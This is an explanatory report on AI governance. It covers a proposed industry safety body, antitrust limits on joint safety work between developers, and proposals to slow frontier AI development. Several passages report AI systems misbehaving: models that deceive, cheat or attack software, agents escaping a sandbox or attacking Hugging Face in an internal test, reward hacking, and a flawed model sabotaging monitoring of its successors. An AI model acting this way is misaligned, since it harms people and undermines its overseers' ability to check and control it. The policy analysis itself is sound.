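Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models who have little influence over its standards. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum thinks that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding an organisation that may not solve the problem.

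Lehane replied that "it's better to try to work together to prioritize safety" and cited the airline industry as a precedent. Airlines exchange safety information while competing for passengers. But they also need government permission to fly, and official investigators examine serious accidents, so his example supports sharing much better than it supports self-regulation.

The developers' better answer is that they also want public rules. According to Claims Journal, Lehane said OpenAI would support bipartisan bills on catastrophic risk, adding "Whatever we can get through". In its governance paper, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before release and to support independent assessments. The three companies also first asked for federal oversight and turned to a private body after the public one stalled, which makes it harder to accuse them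 of inventing SAFA to avoid a regulator.

This does not fully answer the charge, since established companies can also benefit from government rules. A $10 million test is a small expense for OpenAI but might be unaffordable for a start-up. The companies that write the first standards may base them on procedures they already use, and legislators may later make those standards law.

The expected scope of the first assessments is some evidence against the suspicion that the founders are using safety to control their competitors. If Meta and most open developers are outside that scope, the early burden will fall mainly on the founders. But the companies that stay outside can then move faster while members wait for their tests. If SAFA later extends its rules to rivals, it will solve that problem but revive the suspicion.

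SAFA could reduce that fear by applying its threshold to measured capability rather than to named companies or all open models. It could charge small developers less for testing, give outsiders a majority of votes on the threshold, and publish breaches by its founders. These measures would make it harder for the founders to benefit unfairly, but would also reduce the control that makes a members' body attractive to them. In September, the founders had not yet decided how membership would work.

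## Competition law and agreements between developers

A developer is free to delay a model for safety on its own, but it may break competition law if it agrees with its rivals that they will all delay. The law exists to stop such agreements because customers usually get higher prices or worse products when rivals stop competing. A joint slowdown can look much like a cartel (a group of companies that collude) to a court, even if the companies sincerely want to prevent a disaster.

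### The American and European rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law of 1890, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, as illegal "per se", which means that the companies cannot defend them by showing that they had good reasons.

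Courts weigh the effects of most other agreements case by case under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies may answer that it also helps competition, perhaps by making a better product possible, and the plaintiff may reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their loss. If 50 million subscribers proved that a joint two-month delay made their service worth $2 a month less to each of them, their loss would be $200 million and the companies would owe $600 million. The subscribers could collect all of it from any one of the companies, so a small developer takes a large risk by joining an agreement with bigger ones.

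In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include agreements to limit "technical development". Companies can still defend an agreement that meets four conditions:

- it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit
- every restriction in it is necessary for that benefit
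- it leaves substantial competition in the market

Companies judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies, and must prove that it does if the European Commission challenges them. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. The leading American developers all sell in Europe, where an American exemption would not protect them from these rules.

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield studied the conflict between competition law and AI safety in a 2021 article, *AI & Antitrust*, in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology. They assessed proposed types of cooperation separately and found that the legal risk depended heavily on the form and design of each. Assessing each type separately is still better than asking whether "safety cooperation" is legal, because the phrase covers both a warning about a software flaw and an agreement to stop training.

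### Sharing a vulnerability

If a developer discovered that its agents could escape through a flaw in widely used software and warned its rivals, a competition authority would find little to object to, since each company would still decide what to build, what to charge and when to release it.

The legal risk arises when companies share commercial plans along with safety warnings. "Agents can use this server to reach the internet" is a technical warning. "We are holding our next model until March while we fix this" also tells rivals that they will face less competitive pressure until then. An enforcer would look for exchanges that reveal such plans, and for warnings that reach only a favoured group. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which selected companies use its Mythos model to look for security flaws, has drawn this kind of criticism. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, an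 analysis on the competition policy site ProMarket argued that the arrangement could violate section 1.

A company can reduce both risks fairly easily by leaving the exchange to security staff who have no part in pricing or release plans, keeping to technical details, and warning every developer that has the flaw. Each recipient should then decide for itself how to respond.

### A common safety test

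A test that developers design together can favour some of them, even though it does not limit what anyone may sell. In the 1980s, American makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, packed a standards meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of a national safety code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to them. An AI test that required developers to be able to withdraw a model after release could have a similar effect, because every open-weight model would fail, including harmless ones.

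Companies that share a standard can also agree not to exceed it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The companies had the technology to do better. AI developers could similarly pass a shared test and quietly agree that nobody needed to do more.

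An evaluator that works for several developers learns about all their unreleased models, which raises another concern. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates through shared pricing software. According to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the court relied partly on the allegation that each hotel knew its competitors were supplying private data. A shared evaluator should therefore not pass one developer's results or release dates to another.

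Other useful safeguards are published criteria, fees that small developers can afford, and a right of appeal. The developers must also stay free to use stricter tests of their own.

### A joint refusal to release models below a standard

If developers agree not to release any model that fails a safety test, they keep products off the market that some customers would have bought. An enforcer would ask whether the agreement limits output, whether it shuts out a particular rival, and whether a less restrictive measure would work, such as publishing the test results and letting customers and insurers decide.

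In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an argument similar to the obvious defence of these agreements, which is that competition makes AI unsafe. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, saying that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that companies cannot defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The economic models of AI races imply roughly the same thing, so they would be much less useful to a developer in court than to a legislator.

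Developers would do better to argue that a common minimum safety standard helps competition, because buyers cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one and the standard would let them compare models with confidence. This argument applies much better to harm to customers than to harm to third parties, such as a hospital when an escaped AI agent enters its network.

European law may leave more room for such agreements. In 1999 the Commission allowed makers of washing machines to agree to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. It counted the environmental benefit to society as well as the savings on customers' electricity bills. This is probably the closest precedent for a minimum AI safety standard. But developers would have to rely on estimates to prove the standard's benefit, because nobody can yet measure a reduction in the risk of an AI disaster the way they can measure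 a washing machine's electricity use.

A safety agreement between competing developers would be easier to defend under competition law if it named a specific danger, such as help with biological weapons, and let an independent body decide which models passed. It should also expire unless the evidence still supports it.

### A joint pause in training

A joint pause is the agreement most like an ordinary cartel. Customers wait longer for better models and cannot switch to a faster competitor, because the fastest developers have all agreed to pause. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could see such an agreement as a limit on output or innovation.

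A 1969 case shows why enforcers might distrust the reasons competitors give for cooperating. The US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers that year, alleging that they had conspired to delay devices that reduced air pollution. The carmakers had presented their cooperation as a joint effort to develop those devices faster. They settled without a trial. An enforcer reviewing an agreement to pause AI development would similarly want to know whether safety work continued and whether the companies were saving money on research that competition would have forced them to do.

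The companies could notify the government first, tie the pause to one identified risk, set an end date and exempt safety research. These steps wouldn't help much if a court treated the pause as automatically illegal.

Developers can more safely decide alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed its pretraining run, or ask the government to order a pause. American courts have protected joint lobbying since 1961, even for rules that would hurt competitors. But a company takes a legal risk if it invites its rivals to act in the meantime. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, took action against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, because its chief executive had publicly proposed ending a price war. The FTC did not need to show that the rival had accepted.

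### The waiver request and the enforcers' replies

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not think developers had to wait for one. By 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

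Current and former enforcers were mostly unsympathetic. A legal article on Mondaq collects their remarks.

| Official | When | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Lina Khan, former FTC chair | 14 September | Existing laws already deal with dangerous products, and AI has no exemption from them |
| Andrew Ferguson, FTC chair | 15 September | Regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging" |
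| Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division | 19 September | Antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security |
| Stanley Woodward, Associate Attorney General | Reported 21 September | The existing framework is sufficient, and any frontier laboratory with a concern can have a meeting |

The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Ferguson's personal opinion that companies which request "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" set off all his alarm bells. He was objecting to the combination of the two requests. Woodward's remark matters most in practice because he had been overseeing the Antitrust Division directly since the summer.

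These officials agreed that companies could cooperate on safety, but none of them claimed that a joint pause would be legal. Kanter distinguished sharing information about threats from conduct that resembles a cartel. Their statements therefore support the view that existing law allows developers to report flaws, but not that it allows them to agree to stop training.

Private plaintiffs moved faster than the government. On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (another name for xAI) on behalf of other paying users. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's essay within a day. The plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down separately (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

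The case looks difficult for the subscribers. They have to show that there was an agreement, and several executives praising an essay may not amount to one. They also have to show that the agreement harmed them, although the companies kept releasing models that autumn. The Legal 500 describes a related case in which a judge dismissed claims that Google's agreements had held back innovation in search, because the plaintiffs had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend, and a signed agreement to pause would give the next plaintiffs much better evidence.

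### The 2014 statement and the Justice Department's reviews

Companies had similar fears about cybersecurity a decade earlier, when their lawyers warned that exchanging information about attacks might look like collusion. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement that antitrust law did not prevent legitimate sharing. They reasoned that threat signatures and defensive measures are technical and that a rival could learn little from them about prices, output or business plans.

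The statement is a good template for sharing warnings about AI flaws, but a poor one for agreements about when to train or release a model, because it was written on the assumption that companies would keep such business plans to themselves. Warnings about AI flaws can also reveal more than a virus signature does. For example, rivals can learn how capable an unreleased model is from a report that it can break out of a certain kind of sandbox.

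A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review of its plan. The company describes the plan in writing, and the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that these reviews often take months, which is too slow for an urgent flaw. But the agencies can move faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer questions about joint work against COVID-19 within seven days.

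The available forms of protection differ in what they leave uncovered.

| Protection | What a company gets | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's current intentions about one plan | Lawsuits by customers or states, and a later change of mind |
| Policy statement or guidelines | A general account of how federal agencies will enforce the law | Lawsuits by customers or states |
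| Registration under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Case-by-case analysis, and single instead of triple damages | Liability itself, and informal cooperation |
| Exemption passed by Congress | A defence in American courts | Conduct outside its terms, and European law |

General guidance has become scarcer. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and Ferguson has complained that this left businesses "in the dark". The agencies were working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Woodward indicated in September that the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety, but there was no sign of it by early December. The department did publish AI guidance on 3 December, but it covers how prosecutors should judge a company's own controls, according to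 STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

### The exemption before Congress

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026, seven weeks before Amodei's essay. They presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese theft of American models, but it would also protect cooperation to counter weapons development, loss of human oversight and dangerous self-improvement by AI.

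The bill would protect companies when they exchange information about these risks or agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI. Before any joint delay, they would have to tell the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction went. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce the risk.

These conditions are fairly strict, but the safeguards have gaps. The bill's explicit ban on price-fixing, boycotts and other anticompetitive conduct, which the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) mentions in a press release, applies only to the exchange of information. For joint delays, the main protection is the requirement to prove that their only purpose is safety. The notices to the Justice Department would also be secret, so a smaller developer might not learn of an agreement that affected it.

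The bill also gives enforcers less power than an earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta proposed in June.

| | June amendment | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects on delays | Exchanging information to coordinate them | Agreeing on them |
| Who receives notice | The Attorney General and the FTC | The head of the Antitrust Division |
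| When the government can stop companies that act in good faith | If it decides that they are behaving in an unreasonably anticompetitive way | If it shows that they are likely to increase the overall risk |

Under the July version, the government could not stop a sincere safety agreement merely because it greatly harmed competition. That makes the exemption hard to call narrow, though supporters may think this is the purpose of an exemption.

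Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). None of this had become law by the end of November. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, notes that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

### Whether developers need an exemption

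Legal risk can stop companies from cooperating even when they trust each other. In the earlier stag hunt, suppose that the companies can be careful together only by signing an agreement, and that the agreement carries an expected legal cost of 1. Mutual care is then worth 7 instead of 8, and taking care pays when

7p > 6p + 3(1 − p)

or when p, the chance that the rival takes care, is above 0.75 instead of 0.6. At a legal cost of 2, no amount of trust is enough.

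There is some evidence that competition law discourages developers from cooperating. Just Security cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, that antitrust concerns have kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers). Employees of leading developers have also said privately that company lawyers discourage contact with rivals. The article was written by people who helped to develop the bill and so have a reason to stress the problem, but it acknowledges that rivalry also limits cooperation. A company that does not want to share information could use legal concerns as an excuse.

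Developers have cooperated a good deal without an exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and both spent weeks in 2026 discussing a standards body with Google. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that existing routes allow more joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Large companies with many lawyers can probably use these routes more easily than start-ups.

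Critics worry that an exemption would protect the companies that are already ahead. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb costs that start-ups cannot.

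However, a joint pause would be a risky way to protect a lead. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed ones. If the leaders stopped for four months and nobody else did, they could lose most of their advantage. They would benefit much more if new regulations also slowed the followers, so Ferguson's suspicion of the combination is more persuasive than a general suspicion of safety talks.

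The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts in November, and most preferred guidance to an exemption. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) does not name the experts or count their answers, so this is only a rough indication of expert opinion. Their preference makes sense for warnings and common tests, which are probably legal already. A clear statement from the two agencies would reassure cautious lawyers without giving anyone a new power to restrict competition. It would not stop private lawsuits, but plaintiffs would have little to sue about.

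Guidance cannot do the same for a joint pause, because federal agencies cannot make an illegal agreement legal. If a pause is worth having, Congress would have to either permit the companies to agree on one or require it. An exemption would let the companies decide whether and when to pause, but they could not bind a rival that refused. A legal requirement would cover that rival too, and public officials would answer for its effect on competition. By 30 November, Amodei was arguing that only a law could ensure that every developer complied.

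## Proposals to slow development together

A law, treaty or private agreement to slow AI development has to specify who must obey it, what triggers it, what must then stop and who enforces it. The main proposals since 2018 differ widely on these points, and some specify no enforcer.

| Proposal | Who must obey | What sets it off | What stops | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | OpenAI | A careful rival comes close to AGI first | OpenAI's competition with that rival | Nobody outside OpenAI |
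| OpenAI's growth cap (2023) | All leading developers | Capability grows faster than an agreed yearly rate | Growth above that rate | A new international body |
| Amodei's waiting period (2026) | Frontier developers | A developer finishes a much more capable model | Use of that model to build the next one, for 60 to 90 days | A government agency |
| Amodei's safety thresholds (2026) | Frontier developers | A model's capability outruns its safeguards | Training or deployment of the model | A government agency |
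| OpenAI's capability thresholds (2026) | Developers that accept the standard | A model reaches a threshold | Further progress, until safeguards are adequate | Not specified |
| White House accord (2026) | Six companies | Nothing, since it always applies | Nothing | Each company's board |
| Sanders-Casar bill (2026) | Developers under US law | The bill becomes law | Superintelligence for good, and other advanced development for a time | The US government |

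### Promises to step aside or stop

The oldest promise is in OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The company would settle the details case by case, but it suggested a typical trigger: a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

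In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such a promise lowers enmity (how much a team minds losing), so the leader can take more precautions. OpenAI could still mind losing somewhat, since the leader in the earlier example could be completely safe at an enmity of 0.2.

The clause would be hard to apply. OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI, and most developers probably think of themselves as the careful one. OpenAI was a non-profit in 2018 but now has investors who would lose heavily if it stopped competing. Greg Brockman has said that he thinks AGI arrived with OpenAI's Astra model, and if he is right, no rival can build it first.

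The status of the promise is unclear. OpenAI has never announced that it was acting on the clause. Brockman and Sam Altman did not mention the clause in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which set out a plan for common limits in November 2026.

Other leaders, including Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in January 2026, have offered to stop if everyone else does. Such offers can fail even when everyone is sincere, because if three companies each promise to stop once the other two have stopped, none of them will stop. They would do better to sign an agreement that takes effect for all of them on the same day.

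They would also have to decide how many developers must sign before the pact takes effect. If every developer must sign, one refusal would keep all the others racing. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took effect once 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. An AI pact could start when developers with, say, 90% of the computing power used for frontier training had signed. Kyoto is also a warning, because the United States never joined and Canada later withdrew.

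Two promises apply regardless of what rivals do. Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control over the future. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. Neither promise includes a test for when it applies, so only the companies' leaders could make that judgment.

### Amodei's three steps

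Amodei did not support a slowdown in 2023. In his September essay, he argues that models then were too weak to show the faults that matter, and compares studying them to researching human psychology with experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack software, so researchers could learn much more from them. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment, the work of making models pursue the aims their developers intend. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time for more disciplined operations, better testing and research into what happens inside models.

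His first step is to admit embedded evaluators. They would get a desk, a badge, a company computer and much the same access as the internal teams that assess risk, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

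This step is the only one that Anthropic promised to take alone, and it does not slow development by itself. Infobae therefore objects that any actual slowdown in Amodei's plan always depends on someone else. The objection is accurate, but the order of the steps makes some sense because rivals are unlikely to accept a limit that nobody can check.

In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Some of this would need the government's help because of competition law. Amodei thinks coordination would let the companies do the necessary safety work without losing ground to one another. He expects legislation to be slow, so he proposes that they set voluntary standards in the meantime.

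The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei suggests a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and compares it to the SALT treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. He thinks such a limit is barely achievable. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries then added warheads. A speed limit on AI could fail in the same way, because developers would look for ways to advance that it didn't cover.

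### The five principles

On 30 November, Amodei outlined an American law for companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes five principles:

- Developers would assess a model's risks when they started to train it or use it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
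- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help to build its successor until a waiting period had passed.
- Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The first principle would close an important gap, because a law that applied only to released models would not have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

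Amodei prefers the thresholds in the fifth principle to a cap on computing power. A cap is simpler to state, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of chips, so a fixed cap would allow increasingly dangerous models. Thresholds avoid this problem but require a more difficult measurement. Amodei proposes no threshold values himself and would leave them to a qualified agency, such as CAISI in the Commerce Department.

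How much the law would change depends on the power to block. thezvi supports the risk assessments but cannot see how a legislator could write the requirement so that a reluctant company could not game it. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as the real one. The large developers already run most of the proposed tests, so a duty to test adds little unless a bad result has consequences.

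Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they had obeyed every rule. He thinks neither liability alone nor self-regulation is enough, because a single developer that broke the rules could endanger everyone. He would model compulsory safety rules on those for aviation and medicines.

### What a 90-day wait would change

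Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. This is the most precise limit in any of these proposals. He compares the waiting period to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction under control.

Some illustrative numbers show how strong the control would be. Suppose that a developer finishes a new model every 120 days, or about four months, and that each model helps to build the next. During a wait of w days the developer can still use the previous model, which lets it work at a fraction v of its usual speed. It loses w(1 − v) days of work, so the next model takes

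120 + w(1 − v) days

The results for three lengths of wait are:

| Speed with the older model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of usual | 123 days | 132 days | 138 days |
| 50% of usual | 127 days | 150 days | 165 days |
| No progress possible | 134 days | 180 days | 210 days |

A 90-day wait therefore adds far less than 90 days unless work stops completely without the newest model. The first row is probably closest to the situation in 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If all AI assistance roughly doubles the speed, losing only the newest model should reduce that speed by much less than half. The finding is hard to check because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, as Diario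 TI notes, citing TechCrunch.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate and asks readers to imagine six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days. Six 90-day waits would add 540 days, within Amodei's "extra year or two", but only if the developer made no progress during them. If development continued at 50% speed during the 90-day waits, the total delay would be 270 days, and at 80% speed it would be 108. The waiting period alone would probably not give researchers the time Amodei says they need.

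The wait matters more if AI research accelerates. Suppose each model doubles the speed of research, but each new generation still takes the same amount of work. The table shows the day the developer finishes each model, counting from the completion of the current one.

| Model | No wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 165 |
| Second | 180 | 270 |
| Third | 210 | 330 |
| Fourth | 225 | 375 |
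| Fifth | 233 | 405 |

Without a wait, the intervals halve each time and never add up to more than 240 days, so in theory the developer finishes an unlimited number of models before day 240. In practice, chip shortages and the length of training runs would prevent this. The control rod works in the sense that the wait prevents it even in theory, because the speed of research on any given day depends on a model at least 90 days old.

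But development still speeds up. The fifth model comes only 30 days after the fourth, and the developer builds it with much older models. Researchers would also fall behind. They are supposed to study each new model during its waiting period, before it is used to build a successor, but by day 405 the third, fourth and fifth models would all be in their waiting periods at once. For researchers to keep up, the law would have to delay training the next model as well as using the last one. Amodei's fifth principle could do this if the agency set suitable thresholds.

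A developer could weaken the 90-day wait in other ways. It could use that time for work that least needs the newest model, such as a long training run. Since only a much more capable model triggers the wait, the developer could also split one large improvement into several small ones. If the developer sold the new model to the public immediately, a rival might use it for research unless the law covered the rival too.

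### What the exemption for safety work leaves open

Both Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's experiment let the new model do safety work during the wait. The wait is meant to make time for that work, so it would make little sense to withhold the best tool available for it. But safety work is often hard to separate from capability work. Anthropic is revising its training data and reinforcement learning environments to improve alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If a new model repairs an environment that rewards cheating, the next model will probably be more honest, and may also be better at the task.

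If such overlapping work lets the developer recover half of the lost speed in the example with a 90-day wait and an older model at 50% speed, the delay shrinks from 45 days to 22 or 23. Someone would have to decide which projects qualify, and an embedded evaluator could do this better than the team that wants to finish the next model.

The exemption also lets researchers use the model they understand least to work on the safeguards. A model with a hidden fault could write flawed software for monitoring its successors. Anthropic uses a new model this way only after deciding that it is safe for internal use. That reduces the danger, but Anthropic makes the decision before researchers have had the full waiting period to look for problems.

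### OpenAI's capability thresholds

Altman and Brockman published their proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. It would limit how much smarter than people superintelligence may become and separately require developers to show safeguards at each capability threshold. The limit would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, though it could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved.

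OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to be monitorability, or how reliably a developer can follow what a model is doing and why. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on a 22 November essay in which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree in advance on how much monitoring must improve before they pass each threshold. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman wrote that monitoring and alignment would limit progress at first, and that society would soon have to choose how much smarter than people AI should become.

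OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity. Suppose that a model reads two words of a text and had given them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 before seeing them. Its perplexity is

1 / √(1/2 × 1/8) = 4

which means that it was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure is cheap, and it improves smoothly as models grow, so developers can see a threshold coming.

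Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, also has weaknesses as a legal or contractual limit. Results are comparable only if every developer uses the same text and counts words the same way, and a model that has seen the text in training will look better than it is. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. Perplexity is an especially poor guide to the gap between AI and people, since language models have predicted text better than people for years while remaining worse at many other things. OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside perplexity, and the limit may have to depend mainly on those.

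The company has begun publishing its perplexity results despite their commercial sensitivity, and Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common scale. His fifth principle is similar to OpenAI's second, but they differ on enforcement. Amodei would give an agency the power to block a model, whereas OpenAI describes standards that developers share and gives government no particular role.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier AI capability, backed by a new international organisation. Such a cap would slow the leaders but let followers catch up, so leaders would have the most reason to resist it.

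### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September asks the six companies that signed it to monitor their models during training and deployment, particularly for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord also asks the companies to make sure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

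The accord does not require any company to stop or wait. The signatories promise to fix problems they identify, but they can continue training while they do so. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty.

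The accord could still make a later limit on development easier to introduce. Auditors who already know a company's systems could check whether it was keeping to a waiting period. The text also includes the concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which supporters of legislation could cite. Mark Zuckerberg, who has resisted an industry standards body, called the accord a significant positive step, so at least one company that might reject stronger proposals supports it.

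### Treaties and bans

A treaty would need an inspector to check compliance, and in 2023 OpenAI suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An equivalent for AI would inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, test whether it met safety standards, and restrict how its owners deployed it. Smaller projects would need no licence or audit. OpenAI thought that companies could start by voluntarily following the rules such an agency might set, and that individual countries could then adopt them.

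The IAEA can report a state that breaks the rules to the UN Security Council but cannot force it to comply. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later. Enforcement would be even harder for an AI agency that found a breach in the United States or China, because either country could veto Security Council action.

Public campaigns have also called for a treaty. In *AISN #83*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

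The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes further than any of the companies' proposals. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause other advanced development until the United States had comprehensive federal regulation. Ending the pause would therefore require Congress to pass further laws, but would not require researchers to solve a particular safety problem.

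A ban on superintelligence needs a definition of what is forbidden, even if it doesn't need a standard for adequate safety. Current models already surpass people at some intellectual tasks and fail at others. Without a measurable legal limit, a developer could claim that its model was still short of superintelligence, and nobody could be certain of a model's abilities before its developer had trained it. The temporary pause would apply to such models earlier, but it needs its own definition of advanced development.

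### Competitors outside the agreement

Developers that do not sign a slowdown agreement can gain on those that do. Google kept releasing models in the autumn of 2026 while Anthropic delayed its next one. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. In the illustrative case of a 90-day wait, during which a developer works at 50% speed with an older model, the developer moves at about 73% of its former pace. It loses about 100 days of progress a year to a rival that does not wait, enough to erase a three-month lead in less than a year.

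Amodei proposes a law covering every American frontier developer, which would solve the problem within the United States if Congress passed it. The new Congress meets in January 2027. But President Trump rejected a slowdown after the September essay, so supporters would have to change his mind or find enough votes to override a veto.

An American law would not cover developers in China, who may be only six to twelve months behind. At the same rate, a six-month lead would last a little under two years, or nearly four if the older model allowed work at 80% speed. Amodei would also slow Chinese developers through export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on remote access to data centres, and protection against the theft and unauthorised copying of American models. He supports three bills for this purpose. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and doubts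 that China would advance the frontier much on its own if the Americans slowed down.

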